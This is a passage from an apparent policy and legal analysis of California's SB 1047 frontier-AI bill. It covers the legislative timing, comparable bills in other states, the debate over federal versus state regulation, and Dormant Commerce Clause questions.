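The legislative calendar also helped. California's legislature sets deadlines for committees and floor votes, and a bill that misses one usually dies or waits until the next year. In 2024 each house had until 24 May to pass its own bills and until 31 August to pass any remaining bills. SB 1047 passed the Senate on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, three days before each deadline. Newsom then had until 30 September to decide, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September.

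Deadlines of this kind keep a bill from being put off indefinitely, but they don't guarantee a vote. California's appropriations committees kill hundreds of expensive or awkward bills each year, often without explaining why. In Congress, the only hard deadline was the end of the session in January 2025, so the US Senate working group could publish its roadmap two months later than one of its members had expected and leave committees to work out the rest.

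California also has a full-time legislature, unlike many states. Its members work through most of the year, and professional staff analyse each bill before a hearing. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year and Colorado's for 120, while Washington State's had 60 days in 2024. Texas, whose market was perhaps large enough for the state to make demands of frontier developers, held no regular legislative session that year, so a Texas senator with Wiener's aims would have had to wait until 2025.

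The official counts of new laws show the difference in pace.

| | Laws enacted, 2023–2024 | How the count works |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 274 | Public laws of the 118th Congress, numbered in sequence |
| California | 1,907 | Chapters added to the state's statutes, 890 in 2023 and 1,017 in 2024 |

California enacted about seven laws for every one Congress passed. This ratio exaggerates the gap, since many of the state's laws make small corrections to existing ones and Congress often combines dozens of measures in a single act. AI laws are a better comparison. Newsom's office said he had signed 17 generative AI bills in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, while Congress had passed only a few AI provisions, mostly in defense legislation. Newsom signed about 85% of the bills that reached him over the two years, so a legislator who got a bill through both houses could usually expect it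 to become law.

KQED called Wiener "arguably the best positioned" person in the state capitol to pass an ambitious bill and get it funded, because he had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee. However, he had planned the bill before he got the job, and California's very large deficit in 2024 made the job less useful than it sounds. Calvin told Rodriguez that saving money was one reason for dropping the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, when the bill went through an appropriations committee. The chairmanship may still have made colleagues reluctant to oppose him, though there is no public evidence that he used it this way.

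The legislature's technical knowledge is harder to assess. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that several of his fellow legislators knew the subject well. He named Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee; Josh Becker, whose district included part of Silicon Valley; and Jerry McNerney, a former congressman who joined the state Senate only after the veto. In 2024 much of the expertise behind SB 1047 came from its sponsors and the researchers Wiener had consulted. Staff in Sacramento could analyse a bill on frontier models, but there is little sign that they would have come up with the idea themselves.

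Alexander reports that Californians favored Wiener's bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed was fair. That support may have reassured nervous legislators, but it would help explain the venue only if voters in other states had felt differently, and nobody has shown that they did.

Even with these advantages, most California legislators were writing other kinds of AI bills. Axios had counted at least 29 in Sacramento by February 2024. Albergotti described one of the most prominent, a bill on automated decisions about jobs and credit that Microsoft and Workday endorsed. If Wiener had not taken up frontier models, the same legislature, with the same majorities and companies nearby, would probably have produced an AI agenda much like Colorado's.

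### What other states were considering

Legislators in other states were also proposing AI bills. By February 2024, BSA, a software industry group, had counted more than 400 AI bills in 44 states, according to KQED. The table shows some of the more ambitious ones from 2023 and 2024.

| State and bill | Introduced | Main subject | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.31 | Early 2023 | Registration, security and risk assessments for large generative models | No floor vote |
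| New York A.8195 | October 2023 | State licences for high-risk advanced AI systems | No floor vote |
| Utah SB 149 | Early 2024 | Telling consumers when they are dealing with generative AI | Signed in March 2024 |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Early 2024 | Discrimination by high-risk systems | Passed the Senate; the House did not vote |
| Colorado SB 205 | April 2024 | Discrimination by high-risk systems | Signed in May 2024 |
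| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Utah's law was the least restrictive of those that passed. It required disclosure and set up a state office that could relax some rules for companies while they tested new AI products.

Colorado's law applied to systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it let people who lost out ask for a human to review the decision. Connecticut's bill took much the same approach. James Maroney, who wrote it, had organised a group of legislators from many states to study AI together. The Connecticut Senate passed the bill, but Governor Ned Lamont thought it premature and threatened to veto it, and it died in the House in May 2024.

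The Colorado law addressed discrimination, such as a hiring tool that rejected women, while SB 1047 addressed catastrophic risks, such as a model that explained how to make a pathogen. A company could have met every requirement of one and still caused the harm the other was meant to prevent. The two approaches came from largely different groups of people. Maroney was as committed to AI legislation as Wiener, started at about the same time, and had better connections in other state capitols, but he worked mainly on discrimination, while Wiener worked on catastrophe after his year of dinners in San Francisco.

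The Columbia Journalism Review overlooked the first two bills in the table when it wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 was the only state bill so far to grapple with AI and its risks broadly. State senator Barry Finegold introduced the Massachusetts bill several months before SB 294. It applied to generative models above a certain size, but its duties were mostly about privacy, discrimination and labelling. Assemblyman Clyde Vanel's New York bill was closer in subject to Wiener's and in one respect stricter, since developers of the riskiest systems would have needed the state's permission to operate.

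Like California, New York had a full-time legislature, a Democratic governor and large Democratic majorities in both houses. It had a bill on advanced AI from October 2023, but no vote followed, so Democratic control and professional staff were evidently not enough. Unlike California, New York had few frontier developers and no legislator with Wiener's seniority and organised support working on the subject. The events of 2024 cannot show which of these two differences mattered more, but those of the next two years help.

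### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Newsom signed Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked for recommendations from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener introduced SB 53 with the two least disputed parts of the old bill, CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers, and told colleagues he would consider adding more once the experts had reported. When they did, he added their main proposals.

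SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their policies for preventing catastrophes, which The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. They must also report dangerous incidents to the state. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 had been a liability law and SB 53 was mainly a transparency law. A company that has no safety policy has to admit it, and Wiener was relying on embarrassment for much of the law's effect.

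The developers had not moved between the two bills, and Congress had still passed nothing on frontier safety. Newsom's view of the legislation had changed after his own experts endorsed a milder version. This supports the political explanation, although it helps explain why a bill became law more than why Wiener introduced one in California.

New York and Illinois are a better test of whether location mattered. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. In 2024, none of the 13 developers that had trained the largest models, or could soon do so, had its headquarters in either state. A legislature can therefore pass such a law without having the industry nearby.

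New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53, which complicates the reply that New York and Illinois copied a text California had already worked out. The New Republic did write that New York had "replicated" SB 53 and that legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering similar bills.

But New York had an earlier Californian bill to work from, SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June borrowed heavily from it, including its computing and cost thresholds, the term "critical harm" and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Hochul's amendments then removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he and his own colleagues had worked with New York legislators. Illinois could study both states' laws before it finished its own.

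This reply preserves part of the argument from location. The first workable bill was easier to write in California, where Wiener could hear objections from the people who trained the models. He changed SB 1047 repeatedly after talking to open-source developers and to Anthropic, among others. Legislators who wrote later bills did not have to work out again, for instance, that a company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Still, proximity was more a convenience than a requirement, since Vanel had written a bill in New York without a Californian bill to work from, and four US senators drew up a detailed framework in Washington.

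A state that copies a bill still has to find the votes to pass it. New York's legislators acted after seeing a governor veto the original bill under pressure from the industry, and they faced lobbying too. Alex Bores, who carried the RAISE Act in the Assembly, had a degree in computer science and had worked for the software company Palantir. New York already had Democratic majorities and a full-time legislature in 2023, and by 2025 it also had a text to start from and a legislator determined to pass a frontier bill.

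Some of the same advocates also stayed involved. Calvin, who had helped write SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later moved to Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and worked on SB 53 there. People like him had begun to take their knowledge of how to draft a frontier AI law elsewhere, so a state no longer needed a city like San Francisco to get that expertise.

The later laws can't show that New York or Illinois would have acted in 2024 if Wiener had not. By the time those states acted, AI models were more capable, the public had heard much more about them, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order. Legislators across the country had also learned from the fight over SB 1047 that a state could attempt such a law.

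## The view that the state was the wrong place to legislate

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the House Democrat from San Jose, sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. She told him that she rarely gave her views on state legislation and had not expected this bill to move quickly. Over the next month other members of Congress, OpenAI and several trade associations wrote to California officials to oppose the bill. Some of them argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models, even if the Constitution allowed states to do so.

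Much of the criticism in the letters would have applied equally to a federal bill with the same text. Critics objected that California's bill measured danger by computing power and cost, made developers answer for what other people did with their models, discouraged companies from publishing models, and put speculative catastrophes ahead of deepfakes and discrimination. Their objections to legislating at the state level take up less of the letters.

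### Which opponents objected to a state law

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, hardly argued at first that California was the wrong place to legislate. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she noted that the committee had jurisdiction over AI and had written one of the first federal AI laws. But she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, not to leave the subject to Congress. She also supported two parts of the bill, CalCompute and the protection for whistleblowers.

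On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Industry Insider. The passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* are about immature testing methods, far-fetched scenarios and the risk to California's economy.

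Four days later two of the eight made the argument about venue openly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, that they had fought to protect California's laws from federal preemption before, including its privacy laws and the Clean Air Act exemptions that let the state set its own limits on car exhaust. But they wrote that in other cases, including SB 1047, the federal interest was "substantial" and states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". Since they had defended state laws before, they needed to explain why AI was different from cars and privacy.

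Khanna and Nancy Pelosi did not go as far. Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed but objected to the bill "as currently written" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. In a radio interview reported by KQED, she described California as the birthplace of AI and said it had "the responsibility to do the right thing", almost the same premise Hinton had used to support the bill.

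Other opponents also accepted that California could legislate. In a joint letter to Newsom, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups wanted the law to punish people who misused AI, and welcomed bills the legislature was advancing to do that. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that California in particular had "a chance to be a leader" in AI regulation. The number of people who opposed SB 1047 therefore does not reliably show how many thought a state should not act.

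### National security and federal expertise

OpenAI (2024) made the fullest argument against state legislation. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were "best managed by the federal government". The federal bodies he named were the White House science office, the Commerce Department with its AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies. SB 1047 would instead have relied on California's Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon warned that states competing to hire the few people who understood the subject would dilute federal agencies' expertise.

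Suppose a developer finds that biologists who use its model get slightly further towards making a pathogen than biologists who do not. Someone must then decide whether releasing the model would be an unreasonable risk. The answer depends on which steps in making a weapon are hardest and which groups are attempting them, and the federal government keeps much of that information secret. A lawyer in the California Attorney General's office would not normally see it, and a bad decision could endanger people in every state.

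Wiener answered Lofgren by quoting Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, on the danger of leaving such decisions to technology companies. He also reminded OpenAI that Jack Shanahan, a retired general, supported the bill. These endorsements are evidence that the risks deserved a law, but not that a state could administer one.

Anthropic (2024) gave a better answer in a letter that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's. He wrote that California could use federal expertise, because the AI Safety Institute would probably publish guidance on national security risks that the state could include in its own rules. Wiener's bill already required developers to consider that guidance. The state would also need fewer specialists now that legislators had dropped the planned Frontier Model Division.

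Outside guidance would have helped California set standards, but would have been less useful for enforcing them. The Attorney General would still have had to judge particular test results, and could not have compelled an intelligence agency to help. The federal agencies on Kwon's list had the knowledge but no power to make a developer withhold a dangerous model, and Congress was not about to give them that power. His argument is a good reason to prefer a federal law to a state law when both are available, but a weaker reason to veto a state bill when no federal one is close to passing.

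The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association raised the related issue of cost. In a letter to Newsom, SIIA (2024) argued that the federal institute could gather the experts and computing power needed to test models without straining state budgets. California had a large deficit that year, and Wiener had little to say in reply except that his bill made companies do the testing and hire the auditors.

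### A problem that crosses borders

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a state law could not keep a dangerous model out of the state. If SB 1047 stopped a developer from publishing a modified model in California, somebody could publish it in another state and Californians could download it.

Wiener had already partly answered Lofgren, since the bill's duties applied to any company doing business in California. They covered the large American companies but not a developer with no business in the state. A federal law would have had similar trouble with a foreign company whose model anyone could download, but Congress could respond with sanctions or trade restrictions, which California could not.

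As an alternative, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Controls on laboratory equipment would work whichever model supplied the instructions, including a Chinese one, and the federal government is better placed than California to impose them. But they would not address cyberattacks, the other main danger the bill covered, and a state law on developers would not have interfered with them.

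The two representatives added that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. Kwon listed three international AI statements the Biden administration had joined: the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the Seoul Declaration. Nobody on Wiener's side claimed that California could sign treaties. Wiener presented the bill as consistent with the international work, telling Lofgren it would require tests that developers had already promised at the Seoul summit. A stricter California law might have complicated some later negotiation, but in 2024 nobody identified one it would have harmed.

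### The burden of fifty different laws

Kwon wanted federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned Newsom that a "new patchwork" could make open-source models harder to use. Avoiding conflicting state laws is the most common argument for national rules in any industry. It has some force for frontier models because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and that model would have to satisfy every state's law if each state passed its own.

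Companies could easily handle some differences between state laws. If states set different deadlines for reporting an incident, a company can meet the strictest one and so comply with them all. Compliance is harder when states define an "incident" differently, require separate audits by auditors each state has approved, or disagree about what a safety protocol must contain. In the worst case, one state might order a company to publish test results that another wanted kept secret.

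Wiener did not discuss this objection in his letter to Lofgren, but one of the bill's sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice, did. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight* that preemption existed "precisely for this purpose". If they thought state action was inappropriate, they could override it by passing a federal law on the same risks, which Wiener had said he would welcome.

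Gandhi was right about the law, but his answer is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Congress was "mired in gridlock". A Congress that cannot agree on an AI law may also be unable to replace fifty state laws with one, so companies could face the patchwork for years. The opponents had a similar problem, because the sooner they expected Congress to act, the less time a patchwork would have had to do harm.

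No state had passed a frontier safety law by August 2024, so the patchwork that opponents warned about was a prediction that other states would copy California badly. When New York followed, Governor Hochul's amendments moved its law closer to SB 53, California's second attempt. That is slight evidence against the prediction, though a handful of similar laws is a weak test of what fifty legislatures might do.

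OpenAI's position on other state AI laws also makes it doubtful that the patchwork was its main concern. Kwon accepted that states could write laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. Yet fifty different laws on hiring software would burden far more companies than fifty on frontier models, since employers of every size use such software and only a few companies train the largest models. Only the argument about national security distinguishes frontier models from hiring software.

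Kwon also compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said were "primarily regulated by the federal government". That is true, but Congress had left local telephone rates to the states, and California was enforcing its own net neutrality law when he wrote.

A year later, OpenAI (2025) still warned of a patchwork of state rules, with about 1,000 state AI bills under consideration. But by then it also asked Newsom to have California "lead the way" in harmonising state rules with national and global standards.

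### Standards that were not finished

In her first letter, Lofgren complained that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "which does not yet exist". Developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm.

Most of this objection applies to any legislature, because Congress would have had the same unfinished tests. But the federal AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was working out how to measure these risks with the help of the leading companies, and a state that legislated first might commit companies to methods that the federal scientists later rejected. Lofgren cited July advice from another Commerce Department agency, which had told the government to monitor models that anyone can download but not to restrict them for now. California might undercut that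 advice, because she expected SB 1047 to make developers stop publishing such models.

Wiener replied that NIST had issued a detailed draft in July, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. He also corrected her on downloadable models, pointing out that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer still controlled. This correction did not address her worry about liability, which was the larger reason a company might stop publishing such models.

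Gandhi said the claim about NIST was wrong on two counts, because the bill did not make companies follow the guidance and NIST had already released it. He was right on the first, since the final text only required developers to consider the guidance. He overstated the second, because Wiener acknowledged that the July document was a draft, and Lofgren was right that the standards were unfinished. Still, requiring developers to consider federal guidance, whatever it came to recommend, is a sensible way for a state to avoid getting ahead of federal scientists.

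A month after Lofgren's letter, some of the bill's opponents were treating the federal work as a possible basis for state law. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups told Newsom on 6 September that they would support a California measure modelled on the White House commitments and Biden's executive order. They suggested an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on the standards that the AI Safety Institute had "just released". They plainly wanted something milder than SB 1047. But in the same letter they described AI safety as a set of "global issues warranting federal solutions", a view that is hard to hold firmly while offering to support a state bill in 2025.

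### Whether Congress was already dealing with it

Wiener had repeatedly cited congressional inaction on privacy and social media as a precedent. The business groups also disputed that comparison, saying AI was "not nearly the same situation" because federal officials were "taking action".

Lofgren and Eshoo described Congress's work on AI to Rivas. Since 2019 the Science Committee had held 15 hearings in which AI risks were a major focus. The two representatives had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and had worked on federal research programmes and testing facilities. The House AI task force had met dozens of experts. This respectable record supports their claim to know the subject better than most state legislators did, but none of the work placed a duty on any developer to prevent a catastrophe. Both were also in the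 House minority, so they could not bring a bill imposing that duty to a vote themselves.

The federal bills OpenAI cited also would not have regulated frontier models in the way SB 1047 would have. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that his company supported. One would have given the AI Safety Institute legal backing, another would have provided computing for researchers, and the third would have funded AI education. He did not mention the framework from Mitt Romney and his colleagues, which would have gone further than Wiener's bill.

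According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, Wiener told OpenAI that "ideally Congress would handle this", but that it had not and he doubted it would. He and Gandhi answered this objection more convincingly than any other, because their opponents could not name a federal bill that covered the same risks and was likely to pass.

The opponents had a stronger argument about timing, which did not depend on Congress. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that California could still legislate in 2025, whoever won the November elections. If catastrophic misuse was many years away, waiting a year for better evidence would do little harm.

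Lofgren held to her view after the veto, writing in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were "both moving". Others asked her side to show that this work was happening. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024), they reminded members of Congress that they had urged a veto while "citing ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies".

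### The developers disagreed

Kwon wrote that OpenAI was joining "other AI labs" in opposing the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, reported Meta's objection that the bill would make California a less favorable place to develop AI, which concerns the rules themselves more than who should make them.

Anthropic shared OpenAI's premise but reached a different conclusion. Amodei agreed that catastrophic risks related to national security and that, "in theory", the federal government might handle them best. But he was concerned that Congress would not act in "the necessary window of time". He thought models might make serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years, so he saw danger in a delay that the business groups thought harmless. He gave the bill only qualified support.

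The cost of writing a safety policy does not explain why OpenAI and Google opposed the bill and Anthropic did not. Anthropic already had a policy of the kind the bill required and could expect to comply at little expense, but Amodei noted that OpenAI and Google had policies similar to his company's.

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the next California bill, it repeated that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws but added that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

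Elon Musk, who owned xAI, also supported SB 1047. In a late August post quoted by iSideWith, he called it a tough call but said California "should probably pass" the bill, and he compared AI with other products that governments regulate because they might endanger the public. He did not discuss whether Congress should act first. His post shows that the head of a frontier developer could accept a state law, but it offers little argument for one.

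### What Newsom wrote about California acting alone

Newsom vetoed the bill but rejected OpenAI's view that the subject belonged to Washington. Near the end of his veto message, he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the "potential national security implications" of AI. He wrote, "A California-only approach may well be warranted - especially absent federal action by Congress", but said it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

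Newsom rejected the bill because of its design. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention a patchwork of state laws.

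Newsom hedged with "may well be", but he promised to work with the legislature on a solution "including legislation and regulation". He cited the AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks, then still in development, alongside his own agencies' risk analyses as examples of work based on evidence, though his praise for the institute could be read as suggesting that California should wait for it to finish. Earlier in September, ABC News reported, he had told a technology conference that California must lead on AI regulation in the face of federal inaction, even while he worried about the bill's "chilling effect".

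Lofgren praised the veto and Wiener called it a setback, but Newsom had sided with Wiener on the question of venue. In a response published by his office, Wiener said he was glad Newsom agreed that California had "a role to play". Newsom risked little by endorsing state action in principle while vetoing the bill, which was the result the companies lobbying him wanted. He gave better evidence of his support for state action a year later, when he signed SB 53 while Congress had still passed nothing comparable.

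## Whether a state could lawfully regulate frontier developers

Wiener, Newsom and many critics of SB 1047 argued about whether California should regulate frontier developers, but mostly assumed it had the legal power to do so. The main legal threats to such a law were preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade. The Dormant Commerce Clause was the more serious threat to SB 1047 in 2024.

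### Preemption in 2024

Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so a developer had little basis for arguing that federal law preempted SB 1047. It could also have obeyed both the bill and Biden's executive order by sending its test results to the Commerce Department and writing a safety protocol for California.

OpenAI's objection about national security could have been framed as a legal claim that SB 1047 interfered with the president's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with President Clinton's agreements with European governments on compensation. The president's foreign policy can therefore override a state law without an act of Congress. But the statements on AI that OpenAI listed,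 such as the Seoul Declaration, were not agreements of that kind, and nobody had identified a foreign policy that SB 1047 would obstruct.

The net neutrality rulings, including *ACA Connects v. Bonta*, made it harder for a federal agency without regulatory authority to forbid state rules. They were less useful to California on the limits to state regulation of interstate commerce, because the Ninth Circuit decided *ACA Connects* on preemption and SB 822 covered only internet service to customers in California.

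### How the Dormant Commerce Clause works

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court has long inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has not legislated. The text does not mention this limit, and Justice Clarence Thomas has argued for years that it has no basis there.

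The doctrine's firmest rule is that a state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors, and courts almost always strike down laws that do. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let in-state wineries ship directly to customers but restricted out-of-state wineries from doing so.

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), judges should uphold a law that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The company in that case grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The company would have needed a new packing plant costing about $200,000, and the state's only interest was in the reputation of its growers.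 The Court ruled for the company.

Lawyers disagreed about when a state may pass laws that affect conduct in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise not to charge more there than in neighbouring states, which limited what they could charge in Massachusetts. Some lawyers read *Healy* and similar cases broadly to mean that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside its borders, even if the law treats out-of-state businesses the same as local ones.

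That broad rule could have been fatal to SB 1047, since its duties about training would have affected models offered in every other state.

### The pork case

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018. Proposition 12 banned the sale of pork in California from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small stalls. Californians ate about 13% of the country's pork but imported nearly all of it, so the cost of building bigger pens fell mainly on farmers in states such as Iowa and North Carolina.

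The pork producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, since it applied equally to Californian farms. They argued that its practical effect on farming elsewhere made it invalid, and that it also failed under *Pike*. The lower courts dismissed the case before any trial.

On 11 May 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, five to four. All nine justices rejected the broad rule against laws with practical effects in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch read *Healy* and the earlier price cases as decisions about discrimination, because the states in those cases had tried to deny other states' residents the benefit of lower prices. He pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including environmental and tax laws, change what companies do elsewhere. He also wrote that the Constitution does not address what type of pork chops California merchants may sell.

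The justices split over *Pike*:

| Justices | Could judges weigh these burdens and benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes, if the burden was substantial | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

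Six justices were willing to keep using the balancing test for laws like this one, and five thought the producers had alleged a serious burden. The producers lost because only four justices held both views. A different industry with better evidence of harm to the national market might win a similar challenge.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that other states could copy California by banning, for example, fruit picked by immigrants in the country illegally. The Federalist Society notes in its summary of the case that he also listed other parts of the Constitution that might limit such laws, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws. No other justice joined his opinion.

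The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concluded that the decision generally narrowed the doctrine. Wiener published SB 294 four months after the decision, though the timing does not show that he planned around it. The decision helped anyone defending a rule for products sold in California. Before it, opponents could have argued that such a rule was almost automatically invalid if it dictated how companies in other states made the product. After May 2023, they had to prove that the rule discriminated against interstate commerce or burdened it excessively, or show that the state was regulating something other than a product sold in its own market.

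### A developer in Seattle

Suppose a Seattle company with no office in California trains a model in Seattle using $150 million worth of computing, enough for the bill to cover the model. It then sells subscriptions in every state, including California. The bill's duties on security, shutdown and a safety protocol would have applied before training began, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases afterwards.

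The bar on discriminating against out-of-state companies would not have been an obstacle. A San Francisco company would have had the same duties as one based elsewhere, and with so many developers in the Bay Area, much of the cost would have fallen on California's own industry.

Under *Pike*, a judge would have had to estimate the burden, which people in Sacramento disputed. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the requirements as "not onerous" and broadly in line with procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Industry groups quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee called the bill "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in voluntary commitments, federal guidance or foreign law. These were policy arguments, but each side would have needed much the same evidence in court.

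A protocol and an audit would probably cost little compared with $150 million of computing. A ban on release would cost far more, because the company might lose its investment in a model it had meant to sell in all fifty states. Yet a developer's losses do not automatically burden interstate commerce. In a part of the pork opinion that Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined, Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not protect a particular company's preferred way of doing business. The Seattle company would have had a better argument if it could show that California's law was causing Americans elsewhere to lose access to useful models.

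The judge would then have looked at the local benefits. Preventing mass casualties is a weightier purpose than improving the reputation of Arizona's melons, and courts usually give states more room on safety. But the benefit to California is hard to estimate because the catastrophe has never happened. A judge might also have ignored any benefit to people in other states, although the bill's weapons clause covered attacks there. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a case about an Illinois law on company takeovers, the Court said that a state had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere.

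SB 1047 would probably have survived this balancing in 2024, when no other state had a competing law. The result could change if states imposed incompatible requirements on developers, because the patchwork argument depends on an actual conflict between state laws. In 1959 the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a driver traveling between the states would have had to stop and change them.

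The duties before training would have been hardest to defend because a company could violate them outside California. Under Proposition 12, an Iowa farmer can keep pigs however Iowa allows, and a violation occurs only when someone sells the pork in California. SB 1047's duties did not depend on a sale in California. In the version printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer was a person who trained a covered model, and the duties applied "before a developer initially trains" it. If the Seattle company had not met them, it would have broken the law in Seattle, perhaps a year before it had a Californian customer.

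Gorsuch's opinion left room to treat this differently. In a footnote, he distinguished Proposition 12 from the Illinois takeover law, which regulated transactions between people outside the state who had no connection to it. California could answer that the Seattle company has a connection because it sells to Californians. That answer is reasonable if the company already sells in California, stronger once it offers the new model there, and weak if it has never sold anything in California or keeps the model for its own research.

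The penalties could have caused similar trouble. By August 2024 the bill allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation, or $15 million in this example. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states. Washington State had no law against training a model without a safety protocol, so the company could argue that California was fining it for conduct that was lawful there. California had a partial reply, because the final text limited this penalty to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the harm occurred in California, a court would have much less reason to object.

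Legislators could have avoided most of this difficulty by forbidding companies to offer a covered model in California unless they had taken the required precautions during training. A Seattle developer could then ignore California's rules as long as it stayed out of the state's market. Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead defined a developer as someone doing business in the state. Either method would have given California less control over unreleased models, although it would still have had authority over companies that trained them within its borders.

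The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and this duty reached even further. As worded in June, it applied even if the computers were in Oregon and the customer was in Texas. California's case there would have been weaker than its case against the Seattle developer, because the duty could apply even if neither company did business in California.

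### What Andreessen Horowitz argued

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) raised constitutional objections to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, while the legislature was still considering it. The firm argued that the bill failed the *Pike* test because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It correctly noted that a majority of justices had preserved the test in the pork case, but it did not mention that California had won that case.

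a16z argued that the benefits were small, pointing out that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish whoever commits those crimes but don't require developers to test their models or protect them from theft, so they don't provide most of the benefit the bill was intended to have. A stronger objection would have been that the tests didn't work.

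The firm also objected that the bill had no connection to California, because it covered developers whether or not they did business there or dealt with Californians. Courts generally presume that a state law applies only within the state unless the legislature says otherwise, and a16z cited a 2020 decision that California labor law did not cover out-of-state work by a nonresident who worked in California only periodically. The firm concluded that SB 1047 would not bind developers outside the state, so developers could avoid it by leaving, and that Wiener was wrong to say it would still apply to them.

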